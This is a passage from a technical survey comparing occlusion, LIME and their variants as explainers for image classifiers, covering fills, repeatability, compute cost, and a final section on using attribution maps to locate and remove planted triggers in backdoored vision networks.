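| Method | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, Places365 |
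|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, grey | 41.9% | 0.200 | 0.256 |
| Occlusion, inpainted | 39.0% | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| LIME, grey | 28.1% | 0.136 | 0.192 |
| LIME, inpainted | 26.6% | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| Whole image as the box, or random map | about 39% | 0.208 | 0.215 |

Inpainting improved every score, but localisation only slightly. Inpainted occlusion located objects about as well as a box around the whole image, and this measure assumes that the classifier relies on the object. The deletion results are more persuasive, particularly for Places365, where grey occlusion did worse than a random map and inpainted occlusion did better.

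Lindl and colleagues developed this approach further in LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability). They replaced DeepFill with LaMa, a newer inpainter, and extended each mask a few pixels past the superpixel's edge. The extension addresses the main objection to generated fills, that the inpainter may put the hidden object back. In one photograph, a mask covered three rose hips but left slivers visible at the border, and LaMa reconstructed the rose hips from those slivers. With a wider mask, LaMa filled the region with background, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

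Wider masks don't fully solve the problem. If LIME hides the husky's head but leaves the body visible, a good inpainter will probably paint a head. Similarly, if the mask hides the snow in the foreground but not the background, the inpainter will probably fill the gap with more snow. The "wolf" score would then stay high, and the map would show the snow as unimportant even though this classifier relies on it.

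An inpainter can also add evidence where there was none. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird in a photograph and used DeepFill to fill in the background, it added features such as feathers and beaks there. LIME's random masks often hide parts of the object and background together, so both errors can occur in the same explanation.

Lindl and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance to measure how realistic the masked copies look. It compares the features that a network computes for two sets of images. Between 10,000 photographs and 50,000 masked copies of them, the distance was 6.7 for LILI, 30.5 for ordinary LIME and 56.5 for LIME-G. By this measure, LIME-G's DeepFill copies were less realistic than ordinary LIME's copies, which use plain mean colours, so a generative fill isn't necessarily closer to real photographs. The distance is also a poor test of whether a fill removes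 an object, because an inpainter that restored every hidden object would score close to zero.

Their test of the explanations themselves crops the image to the smallest rectangle that contains the high-scoring regions, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. If the crop takes up a share $a$ of the image and the class probability is $p$, the score is

$$s = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log p$$

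A lower score means a smaller crop preserves more of the prediction. This test needs no fill, although stretching the crop can distort the object. The mean score over 100 images was −1.625 for LIME, −1.744 for the best LIME-G setting and −1.816 for LILI with masks extended by 3 pixels. LILI's advantage over LIME is equivalent to a 21% higher probability for a crop of the same size.

That is a useful improvement if further tests confirm it, but 3 pixels was the best of four settings that Lindl and colleagues tried on the same 100 images. At 8 pixels, LILI scored −1.692, and its advantage over LIME was only about a third as large as at 3 pixels. They tested only InceptionV3, and LILI's rankings were slightly less repeatable than LIME's.

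### Switching off activations

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, object that a generative fill adds another black box to the explanation. Their alternative leaves the pixels alone and switches off the parts of the network that respond to the hidden region. It works on convolutional networks that have already been trained:

1. Run a layer of the network on the image.
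2. For each position in the layer's output, compute the share of its inputs that the mask keeps.
3. If that share is not above a threshold $\tau$, mark the position as hidden.
4. Set the activations at the hidden positions to zero before the next convolution, and repeat with the updated mask.

When the mask hides nothing, the modified network gives exactly the same output as the original. The procedure requires access to the network's internals, so occlusion and LIME are no longer black-box methods when they use it.

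It also has its own leakage problem. A convolution filter at the edge of the mask covers both hidden and visible pixels, and the program can't separate their effects afterwards. With $\tau = 0$, which Chanchal and colleagues used in all their experiments, a position stays active if any of its inputs is visible. LIME's irregular superpixels have long borders, so many positions could be affected. Zero activations may represent absence more naturally than black pixels, but a large block of them can still be unlike what the later layers received in training.

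To evaluate explanations, Chanchal and colleagues searched for a minimal set of pixels sufficient for a network to predict the original class. They then pasted this set onto 100 other backgrounds and counted how often the network still predicted that class, which they call robustness. They used three networks and 150 images from each of three datasets. They report an advantage of 30–40% in average robustness over other methods, and they found no single fill colour that was consistently best.

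For LIME, they plot the robustness without stating figures, but they do give the sizes of the pixel sets. The table shows the average share of an ImageNet image needed to keep 90% of the original confidence:

| Network | Zero fill | Average fill | Minimum fill | Maximum fill | Activations off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.7% | 16.5% | 26.9% | 38.2% | 25.5% |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 18.7% | 18.4% | 31.3% | 25.5% | 32.6% |
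| RegNetY | 7.2% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 25.1% | 14.6% |

For RegNetY, changing only the fill changes the size of the sets by a factor of more than three. Switching off activations gives sets about twice as large as a zero fill does, and a larger piece of the object is more likely to be classified the same way on a new background. Some of the gain in robustness may therefore come from the larger sets, and a fairer comparison would use sets of equal area.

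The small sets have a weakness too, because the fill may supply some of the evidence. For one photograph of an ibex, four different fills each produced a set that contained no part of the animal, yet EfficientNet-V2 still classified the image as an ibex. With activations switched off, the set did overlap the ibex, which looks more sensible, but one plausible example doesn't establish faithfulness.

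### Correcting the classifier's output

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the fill and the network unchanged and correct the logits instead. Their method, MCal, collects the vector of logits $v$ for many masked images and fits a linear correction

$$R(v) = Wv + b$$

so that the corrected prediction for each masked image matches the network's prediction for the intact one. For two classes, this means estimating only six numbers, and the fitting problem is convex, so there are no inferior local solutions in which an optimiser could get stuck. Fitting a separate correction for each share of hidden patches worked better than using one for all masks.

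Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias towards particular classes by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on intact images. On medical data, MCal often reduced this difference more than retraining or changing the architecture did, without lowering accuracy. On brain scans, it also improved the rankings of LIME and of SHAP, a related method based on Shapley values. The highest-ranked regions alone better preserved the network's original confidence. Sridhar and colleagues distinguish their work from a 2025 paper by Decker, Tresp and Buettner, which corrects the confidence of predictions on masked inputs rather than the shift towards particular classes.

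How much the correction can change a LIME map depends on which score LIME explains. If it explains logits, the linearity of the regression gives the new coefficient of region $j$ for class $c$ directly:

$$\tilde{\beta}_{jc} = \sum_k W_{ck}\, \beta_{jk}$$

The corrected map is then a fixed mixture of the maps for the individual classes, and $b$ has no effect on it. The ranking of regions can change, but a region with a coefficient of zero for every class stays at zero. With probabilities, $b$ also matters, because softmax turns a constant shift in one logit into changes of different sizes.

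MCal's training target is a more serious concern. Even when a mask covers the tumour, MCal pushes the corrected prediction towards "tumour" because that was the answer for the intact scan. The correction could therefore weaken the drop that an explanation should measure. The bias measure wouldn't reveal this, because it compares only overall class frequencies. A network that assigned labels at random in the right proportions would show no bias.

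Before relying on the corrected scores, a user should cover the tumour in scans where its position is known and check that the "tumour" score still falls. With 1,000 classes, $W$ has a million entries and can easily overfit, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a penalty or a diagonal matrix, which only rescales each class's own logit. Positive rescaling doesn't change LIME's ranking for a single logit, so any improvement from such a diagonal matrix has to come from explaining probabilities instead.

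## Cost and repeatability

Researchers use the word "stability" for three different properties of an explainer:

- repeatability between random seeds;
- sensitivity to settings, such as the patch size, the number of superpixels or the fill;
- sensitivity to the image, meaning how much the map changes after a small alteration, such as slight noise, that leaves the prediction intact.

Occlusion gives exactly the same map when rerun with the same settings, but another patch size may give a very different one. LIME's map can change between runs because its masks are random. It can also change with LIME's many settings and with slight noise in the photograph, which can move the superpixel borders. Stability doesn't show that a map is right, since an explainer that always marked the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable but tell us nothing about the classifier.

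Most of the studies below use two measures to compare maps. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the local averages and contrasts of two maps and equals 1 if they are identical. The Spearman rank correlation compares only the maps' rankings of the pixels or regions.

### Patch sizes and seeds

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) describe *SAM* as the first systematic study of how settings affect attribution maps. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs with GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version of each. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand small malicious changes to the pixels. For occlusion, they compared the map from a 29-pixel patch with maps from patches of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels, all at a stride of 3. They also compared a 53-pixel patch with patches of 52 and 54. For LIME with 50 superpixels, they compared the map from one seed with maps from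 four others. The table gives the average SSIM.

| What changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet, adversarial | ResNet-50, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion patch, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Occlusion patch, by 1 pixel | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LIME seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

On the two ordinary networks, a new seed changed LIME's map more than a new patch size changed the occlusion map. However, the study stretched every LIME map to the full range of values but not the occlusion maps, so two nearly blank occlusion maps counted as similar. *Explaining an image classifier’s decisions using generative models*, the supplement to Agarwal and Nguyen's paper on generated fills, reports a similar experiment on ResNet-50. Occlusion maps made with different patch sizes had an average SSIM of 0.70 and a rank correlation of 0.40, while LIME maps made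 with different seeds had 0.55 and 0.57. Patch size is therefore the bigger problem by rank correlation, and the seed is by SSIM. Rank correlation can understate similarity, though, because it penalises a reordering of pixels whose scores are all close to zero. The right measure depends on how a guided procedure uses the map.

The patch-size problem is clearest in an artificial test by Bansal and colleagues, in which no single patch size would have suited both pictures of a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball.

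A map that barely changes can still lead to a different result. Changing the patch by one pixel left the SSIM above 0.9, yet the localisation error of a single image varied with a standard deviation of 0.09 for GoogLeNet (average 0.35) and 0.12 for ResNet-50 (average 0.46). A box drawn from a map usually counts as either a hit or a miss, so a few pixels near the threshold can decide the outcome. The same can happen in a guided procedure that draws a box around the top region.

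The study also separated errors that average out over many images from errors that don't. With ResNet-50, a single image's insertion score varied across LIME seeds with a standard deviation of 0.04. Averaging over 1,735 images reduces this noise to about 0.001 (0.04 divided by the square root of 1,735). Changing the number of superpixels moved the average insertion score 130 times as much as changing the seed. That ratio is so large partly because the seed effect is tiny, but it still implies a shift of roughly 0.1. A procedure that uses thousands of maps may therefore be little affected by LIME's seed noise but still inherit the full effects of its segmentation. A procedure that acts on a single map is exposed to both.

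Bansal and colleagues also found that LIME produced different maps with 500 samples than with 1,000. The additional 500 masks are random too, so the comparison mostly measures the same sampling noise and doesn't show a separate weakness.

### Small changes to the image

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) introduced FASS, a benchmark that measures how much an explainer's maps change when the image is altered. FASS rotates each image by 15 degrees, moves it sideways by 20 pixels, brightens it by half, adds noise or applies heavy JPEG compression. It then compares the maps before and after, but only if the classifier's top label has stayed the same. If noise changes the label from "husky" to "snowplough", the second map explains a different decision and should look different. Without this rule, the benchmark would count the classifier's instability against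 the explainer. The rule checks only the label, so a pair still counts if the probability of "husky" falls from 0.95 to 0.40, a limitation that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge.

FASS doesn't test occlusion. It covers LIME, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. These are the average results for ImageNet:

| Explainer | SSIM | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 100 values |
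|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The table gives rank correlations on the usual scale from −1 to 1. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar publish them on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no relationship. LIME's value on that scale is 0.58, and they conclude that LIME preserves the ranking comparatively well even though its regions move. On the usual scale, 0.58 becomes 0.16, so LIME preserves very little of the ranking.

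Several features of the test lower LIME's scores. The altered image gets a new segmentation, so even with the same seed, the masks no longer hide the same regions, and the comparison includes LIME's sampling noise. The overlap measure takes the 100 largest of 150,528 values, but with about 100 superpixels, each superpixel contains about 1,500 identical values, so the choice of 100 among them is arbitrary. The benchmark also compares maps pixel by pixel after a rotation or shift, which penalises a map for moving with the object, as a faithful map should. Grad-CAM's map has only 7 by 7 cells before enlargement, so a shift of 20 pixels affects it less.

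The published figures also contradict each other. The highest retention rates listed for the five alterations average 41%, but the reported average for ImageNet is 63%. Grad-CAM's lowest reported score among the four architectures on ImageNet is 0.790, but its reported average over them is 0.722. Grad-CAM's lead over LIME is probably too large for these discrepancies to reverse, but the exact values need checking against the released code.

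For occlusion, a user can run a similar test by computing two more maps, one of the photograph with slight noise added and one of the photograph shifted by a few pixels. The user shifts the second map back before comparing it with the original map. Any remaining difference comes from the classifier, the border or the position of the patches relative to the object.

### Why two studies disagree about generated fills

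Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME became more repeatable when a generative model filled the hidden regions, but Lindl and colleagues found plain LIME more repeatable than either of the generative versions they tested.

Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME and LIME-G, their generative version, five times on each of 1,000 images, with 500 masks per run. They averaged the similarity over all ten pairs of maps. These are the results for ImageNet:

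| Method and number of superpixels | SSIM | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, 50 | 0.553 | 0.573 |
| LIME-G, 50 | 0.647 | 0.667 |
| LIME, 150 | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| LIME-G, 150 | 0.371 | 0.379 |

Lindl and colleagues used ten runs on each of 100 images and calculated Kendall's W, which measures the agreement among several rankings. For $m$ runs that each rank $k$ regions, it is

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2 (k^3 - k)}$$

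where $S$ is the sum of squared differences between each region's total rank and the average total. It is 1 for identical rankings and, on average, $1/m$ for random ones. LIME scored 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME-G 0.723. Kendall's W also gives the average rank correlation between two runs:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

With ten runs, the three values correspond to correlations of 0.88, 0.84 and 0.69. LIME-G's 0.69 is close to the 0.67 in the earlier study. Plain LIME differs more between the studies, rising from 0.57 to 0.88.

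The results most likely differ because the two studies used different fills for "plain LIME". Agarwal and Nguyen used grey, and they observed that grey copies often score near zero whichever region is missing, so the regression has little to fit except noise. Lindl and colleagues used each superpixel's mean colour, which disturbs the picture less. The results are compatible because a generated fill can be more repeatable than grey and less repeatable than the mean colour.

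The later study also differed in other ways that favour plain LIME. It used LIME's default of 1,000 masks, twice as many as the earlier study. It measured only the ten superpixels with the largest average weights, whose order is easier to reproduce than that of dozens of superpixels with weights near zero. It also extended the masks of LIME-G and LILI by 5 pixels, so hiding one region altered its neighbours. Lindl and colleagues add that what an inpainter puts in a region depends on what else is hidden, whereas the mean colour is always the same. The two studies also used different networks and segmentation.

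The type of photograph also matters. In the earlier study, LIME-G had its clearest advantage on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, while Agarwal and Nguyen found grey LIME more repeatable mostly on birds and medium-sized objects. To isolate the effect of the fill, an experimenter would have to run all three fills on the same images with the same network, segmentation and masks.

The most repeatable fill for masked regions is not necessarily the best. If a fill changed nothing in the image, every masked copy would get the same score and every region would get a coefficient of zero, so all runs would produce the same empty map.

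### How many masks LIME needs

With $n$ masks that count equally, the standard error of a LIME coefficient is roughly

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the surrogate model's typical error on fresh masks. The default kernel changes this very little for 50 superpixels. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many forward passes.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.2 and two regions have true coefficients of 0.10 and 0.08. With 1,000 masks, the standard error is 0.013 for each coefficient and 0.018 for the difference between them, so LIME puts the two regions in the wrong order about 13% of the time. With 4,000 masks, this falls to about 1%. In general, putting two regions in the right order 97.5% of the time takes about

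$$n \approx 31\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

masks, where $\delta$ is the gap between the coefficients. In this example, that is about 3,100. A gap of 0.10 would need only about 120. The number of masks therefore depends on which distinction the user needs. A program that deletes one dominant region needs far fewer than one that ranks all 50.

*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) repeated explanations 200 times and found the same pattern. Agreement between the repeats, measured by Kendall's W, was very low below about 200 samples and then rose steadily. The paper's main figures come from tabular data on house prices, but it reports the same result for images.

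Two trial runs are enough for an estimate of the number of masks a particular image needs. If runs of a given size agree with correlation $r$, the averages of $k$ such runs agree with correlation

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k - 1)\,r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula from the theory of psychological tests, where $k$ is the factor by which a test is lengthened. It strictly applies only to the ordinary correlation coefficient, but it gives a rough estimate for rank correlations. With grey LIME and 50 superpixels, Agarwal and Nguyen measured 0.573 at 500 masks. Reaching 0.9 would take about seven such runs, or 3,500 masks. With 150 superpixels, they measured 0.155, and reaching 0.9 would take nearly 25,000 masks. Tripling the number of superpixels would thus require about seven times as many masks.

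A practical procedure is:

1. Compute the segmentation once and reuse it. The LIME package also passes a random seed to quickshift, so the superpixels themselves may otherwise change between runs.
2. Run LIME two or three times with 500 or 1,000 masks each.
3. Correlate the coefficients region by region. Correlating pixels would give large superpixels more influence.
4. Use the formula to estimate how many runs are needed, and draw that many.
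5. Fit one regression to all the masked copies together, so that no forward pass is wasted.
6. Check that whatever the next program uses, such as the top region or a box around the top five, is the same in separate halves of the sample.

If even a second LIME run takes too much compute, the user can bootstrap the first one by resampling its masked copies with replacement and refitting the regression, a few hundred times over. This shows how much the coefficients vary and requires no additional forward passes.

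Using more masks reduces only the sampling noise, not errors from the fill or the segmentation.

### Forward passes and seconds

LIME is no longer slow for an ordinary photograph. Zhao and colleagues could run only about 100 masks through the InceptionV3 network in 20 seconds. On a recent GPU, Lindl and colleagues produced a complete LIME explanation for the same type of network in 4.4 seconds. At that rate, an occlusion map with 170 passes would take less than a second. LIME-G and LILI, which use generated fills, took about 9 and 12 seconds, so a generated fill can almost triple the time without adding any passes through the classifier.

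The difference becomes serious for very large images. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) compares existing explainers with a new method, WaFR (Wavelet Find-and-Refine), on a tumour classifier for microscope slides of 1 to 5.5 billion pixels. The table gives each method's run time on one slide with an H100 GPU and its average AUROC over the slides with tumours. AUROC is the probability that a tumour patch scores higher than a nearby patch without tumour, so 0.5 is chance.

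| Method | Time (seconds) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| WaFR | 6.3 | 0.949 |
| h-Shap | 255 | 0.922 |
| LIME | 6,390 | 0.744 |
| RISE | 38,691 | 0.608 |

LIME was clearly better than occlusion at marking tumour tissue, but it took about 10,000 times as long, nearly 1 hour and 47 minutes. The occlusion map used only 50 passes, which would correspond to a 7 by 7 grid plus the original slide, with patches thousands of pixels wide. With patches that large, the map's imprecision is unsurprising. Finer patches quickly increase the running time, because the number of passes grows with the square of the image's width in patches.

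The number of passes also predicts run time poorly here. The program divided each slide into tiles and reused the stored results for tiles that a mask had left unchanged. Occlusion changes one part of the slide at a time, so most of the results can be reused. LIME's masks change regions all over the slide, which probably explains much of its run time. h-Shap, which repeatedly divides the image into quarters and computes Shapley values, made 27,968 passes on this slide in 255 seconds. HSIC, which uses random masks as LIME does, took 766 seconds to make only 4,096 passes.

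Danese and colleagues also compared methods at roughly equal numbers of passes, using crops from the slides and synthetic scenes with one checkerboard target each. They measured the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lay inside the target. They published differences from WaFR's score, so the values for occlusion and LIME below are approximate.

| Image width (pixels) | Passes, synthetic | Occlusion | LIME | Passes, crops | Occlusion | LIME |
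|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 175 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 316 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 1,024 | 191 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 369 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 2,048 | 220 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 407 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 4,096 | 224 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 487 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 8,192 | 195 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 559 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Neither method was better overall. Occlusion did better on the tumour crops at every width except the largest, while LIME did better on the synthetic scenes at 1,024 pixels and above. A few hundred passes is also a hard test for LIME, because its coefficients are still noisy at that point.

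Occlusion's steep drop on the synthetic scenes exaggerates its weakness. With 195 passes, occlusion divides an image 8,192 pixels wide into patches about 585 pixels wide, but the targets were at most 256 pixels wide. All the pixels in the top-scoring patch have the same score, and the test picks one at random. Even if occlusion always found the right patch, the chosen pixel would land inside a 64-pixel target only about 1% of the time. LIME can do better because a superpixel may follow the outline of the checkerboard.

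One way to reduce the number of passes is to search coarsely and then look more closely at the patches that matter. WaFR starts with a 4 by 4 grid, divides the squares with large score changes into quarters and repeats this down to a minimum size. A regression on 127 random masks then ranks the remaining areas. On the synthetic scenes, each doubling of the image width added only about five passes, and the highest-scoring pixel was inside the target at least 99.5% of the time. On the tumour crops, it was inside 52% to 64% of the time. Danese and colleagues warn that the search can miss redundant evidence, such as two areas of snow that can each stand in for the other, so the method keeps occlusion's main weakness.

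### S-LIME, BayLIME and DLIME

Several variants of LIME are designed to make its explanations more repeatable. S-LIME, which Zhou, Hooker and Wang published in 2021, chooses the number of samples automatically. It adds features to the surrogate model one at a time, testing at each step whether the strongest candidate would still rank above the runner-up in a new random sample. If the test is inconclusive, S-LIME estimates how many more samples it needs and draws them, up to a limit.

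S-LIME requires additional forward passes, and their number is hard to predict because it depends on how close the candidate regions are in importance. Halving the gap between two regions quadruples the number of masks needed. If the front snow and the back snow matter equally, no sample can separate them, and S-LIME continues until it reaches its limit. S-LIME controls disagreement between seeds but does not change the effects of the fill, the segmentation or the kernel.

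BayLIME instead adds information from outside the sample. Zhao and colleagues replace LIME's regression with a Bayesian one, which starts from a prior estimate of each coefficient and revises it in the light of the masked copies. In the simplest case, with one region, the result is a weighted average:

$$\mu = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha \pi N}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha \pi N}{\lambda + \alpha \pi N}\,\hat{\beta}$$

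Here $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, $\hat{\beta}$ is the coefficient from the masked copies, $N$ is the number of masks that keep the region, and $\pi$ is the weight of each mask. $\lambda$ measures confidence in the prior, and $\alpha$ measures how precisely the surrogate fits the classifier. If $\lambda/\alpha$ is 20 and $\pi$ is 0.5, the prior accounts for 44% of the result after 100 masks and 7% after 1,000. If $\lambda/\alpha$ is 200, the prior's share is 89% and 44%, respectively.

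Zhao and colleagues tried taking BayLIME's prior from Grad-CAM maps, LIME explanations of similar inputs, and the output of a tool that searches for planted triggers. This information made BayLIME more repeatable than LIME and less sensitive to the kernel width, because neither the random seed nor the kernel affects the prior. When no such information was available, the prior estimate was zero and BayLIME was no more repeatable than LIME.

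This gain is partly automatic because every run includes the same prior. If the prior received all the weight, the runs would agree perfectly without using the classifier's outputs at all. Zhao and colleagues warn that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". Their better evidence for BayLIME comes from deletion and insertion tests on 1,000 images for each sample size. With Grad-CAM as the prior, BayLIME beat both Grad-CAM and LIME at roughly 100 to 400 samples, and its advantage over LIME shrank as the number of samples grew. BayLIME is therefore most useful when forward passes are limited and a reasonable prior is available. A Grad-CAM prior also requires access to the network's internals, which LIME does not.

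DLIME, which Zafar and Khan proposed in 2019 for medical diagnosis, removes the random step, so the same case always gets the same explanation. It groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster closest to the case being explained, and fits the linear model to the real cases in that cluster. But the user needs the training data, and the explanation depends on the clustering and on how many similar cases the data contain.

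DLIME was designed for tables, where every patient has the same columns. The superpixels of one photograph have no counterparts in another, so the method doesn't transfer directly to LIME for images. Fixing the random seed would give an image explanation the same perfect repeatability without extra computation, but it would also preserve any error in that particular sample. GLIME reduces the noise itself by drawing masks closer to the original image, although its results still vary with the seed.

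## Locating and removing planted triggers

A backdoored classifier behaves normally until a planted trigger appears in the image. A defender who suspects a trigger can compute an attribution map for the predicted label, draw a box around the high-scoring area, replace the pixels inside it and classify the image again. If the box contained the trigger, the correct label should return. Researchers also test explainers on this task, because whoever planted the trigger knows which pixels changed the label.

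### One removal step for every explainer

Lin and colleagues swapped explainers while keeping the removal step the same, testing occlusion, feature ablation, LIME and four gradient-based explainers. They prepared 36 backdoored networks based on VGG16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, with the trigger either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. In 18 networks, a grey square of 20, 40 or 60 pixels led to a single target label. In the other 18, eight triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape led to eight labels.

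They drew 100 test photographs from ImageNet and added the triggers. An edge detector outlined the bright areas of each map, and the smallest rectangle around all the edges became the box $B$. They compared it with the true trigger area $T$ by intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap T|}{|B \cup T|}$$

IoU is 1 for a perfect box and 0 for one that misses the trigger. They then copied the original photograph's pixels into the box and measured how often the network gave the correct label, which the table calls the repair rate. Each entry lists IoU and then the repair rate, both averaged from their published results for nine networks.

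| Triggers | Occlusion | Feature ablation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target, corner | 0.46 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.84 | 0.47 / 0.79 |
| One target, random position | 0.29 / 0.51 | 0.34 / 0.58 | 0.39 / 0.84 |
| Eight targets, corner | 0.64 / 0.98 | 0.52 / 0.87 | 0.42 / 0.99 |
| Eight targets, random position | 0.38 / 0.76 | 0.37 / 0.77 | 0.27 / 0.95 |

Of the seven explainers, LIME had the best repair rate on 8 of the 18 single-target networks and 14 of the 18 multiple-target ones, though it tied with occlusion on five of those 14. Many of the other gaps are too small to matter, since a repair rate measured on 100 images has a standard error of up to 0.05. Some repair rates seem to come from far fewer images. For shape triggers at random positions, every repair rate is a multiple of 1/4 on VGG16 and of 1/7 on ResNet-50, which suggests samples of four and seven images.

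The repair test must also have used mainly photographs that the network classified correctly without the trigger, rather than a random sample. AlexNet classified at most half of the clean images correctly, yet several of its repair rates are 1.00.

The three masking methods took longer than the gradient-based ones. Feature ablation was the slowest, at more than 75 seconds per map for VGG16 on a Tesla T4 graphics card. With 50 groups it would need only 51 forward passes, so the test probably divided the image into many more groups.

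### Large triggers at random positions

Occlusion did worst with a 60-pixel trigger at a random position on VGG16. Its IoU was 0.10 and its repair rate 0.09, compared with 0.42 and 0.68 for LIME. With the same trigger in the corner, occlusion had an IoU of 0.54 and a repair rate of 0.45, compared with 0.43 and 0.60 for LIME. The removal step inherited almost all of the error in occlusion's map, because restoring the wrong part of the picture leaves the trigger in place.

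Lin and colleagues blame the fixed grids of occlusion and feature ablation, which can't adapt to a trigger that can be anywhere, whereas LIME's superpixels can follow its outline. Occlusion's repair rates support this explanation only in part:

| Trigger width | Corner: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | AlexNet | Random: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
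| 40 pixels | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 60 pixels | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The 40-pixel trigger was the hardest for all three networks when placed in the corner. A grid could cause this if its steps suited triggers of 20 and 60 pixels better than one of 40. But at random positions, the repair rate fell steadily as the trigger grew. Poor alignment should most affect small triggers, which a grid line can easily split, so the steady fall needs another explanation. Feature ablation also used a fixed grid, yet it reached an IoU of 0.38 and a repair rate of 0.35 with the 60-pixel trigger at random positions on VGG16, several times the values for occlusion.

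The size of the patch may matter more. A trigger wider than the patch never fits under it. If the part left visible is enough to produce the attacker's label, the score hardly drops at any position. The parts of the trigger are then duplicated evidence, like the two areas of snow. A plain grey square can form one superpixel at any size, so LIME can hide all of it at once. But patch size alone doesn't explain why occlusion did better in the corner. A network trained with the trigger always in the same place may have learned to depend on particular parts of it, but Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

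Some of the corner's advantage in IoU comes from geometry. A box that extends 20 pixels beyond a 60-pixel trigger on every side has an IoU of 0.36 in the middle of an image. In the corner, the image border cuts off the excess on two sides, and the IoU rises to 0.56.

Two further runs could separate the causes. Alignment was the problem if a shifted grid recovers the trigger, and patch size was if a 60-pixel patch does. Lin and colleagues used default settings for every explainer and acknowledge that other settings might have done better, so their comparison shows only that one configuration of occlusion misses large triggers, not that occlusion does so in general. Their paper doesn't give the patch size or stride for occlusion, but they released their code with the 2021 conference version.

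### Poor boxes and perfect repairs

For triggers that differed in shape, LIME's repairs were excellent even though its boxes were poor. With the trigger in the corner, LIME's IoU was 0.18, 0.17 and 0.18 on the three networks, but its repair rate was 1.00 on all of them. On VGG16, occlusion had an IoU of 0.64 and also had a repair rate of 1.00.

Oversized boxes would explain this. Because the repair uses the original photograph's pixels, any box that contains the whole trigger, however large, restores the photograph exactly. A box around the entire image would give perfect repairs with an IoU of 0.07 for a 60-pixel trigger and 0.008 for a 20-pixel one. Undersized boxes would explain the result much less well, because a box inside the trigger with an IoU of 0.18 would leave 82% of the trigger visible, and that remainder would have to have no effect on the network's output in every image.

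Lin and colleagues also measured how much of the image still differed from the original after the repair:

$$\text{RD} = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_0}{\lVert x \rVert_0}$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\hat{x}$ is the repaired image and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries. The value is zero when the box encloses the trigger and positive when the box is too small. LIME's values were lower than the other explainers', which is consistent with its boxes being oversized. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, which also combined low IoU with high repair rates, Lin and colleagues confirm that the marked region covered the whole trigger. They do not report how much of the trigger fell inside LIME's boxes, which would confirm or rule out this explanation.

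The likely size of LIME's boxes depends on the width of the multiple-target triggers, which the paper gives as 20 pixels in the main text and 60 in the appendix. If the boxes enclosed the trigger, an IoU of 0.18 means a square about 47 pixels wide in the first case and 141 in the second. Filling either box with the original pixels is harmless, but a defender without those pixels would have to invent the content of the larger box, which would cover 40% of the photograph.

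LIME's IoU also varied with the trigger's pattern. In the corner, it averaged 0.67 for triggers that differed in colour, 0.40 for texture and 0.18 for shape. Occlusion's averages were 0.60, 0.70 and 0.62. A plausible reason for LIME's variation is that a patch of uniform colour becomes its own superpixel, while an irregular shape gets merged with its surroundings. LIME's boxes thus depend on how the segmentation handles the pattern, while occlusion's depend more on the trigger's position and size. Occlusion's errors showed up in the results of the repair step, but many of LIME's did not.

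### Giving every explainer the same number of pixels

Fixing the size of the marked area prevents an explainer from scoring better by marking too much. Zhao and colleagues did this when they tested BayLIME, their version of LIME with prior information, on 500 traffic-sign images with triggers. LIME and BayLIME each marked exactly as many pixels as the trigger contained. The prior came from Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the smallest pattern that can trigger each label.

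| Backdoored network | Neural Cleanse, IoU | LIME, IoU | BayLIME, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
| TrojanAttack | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |

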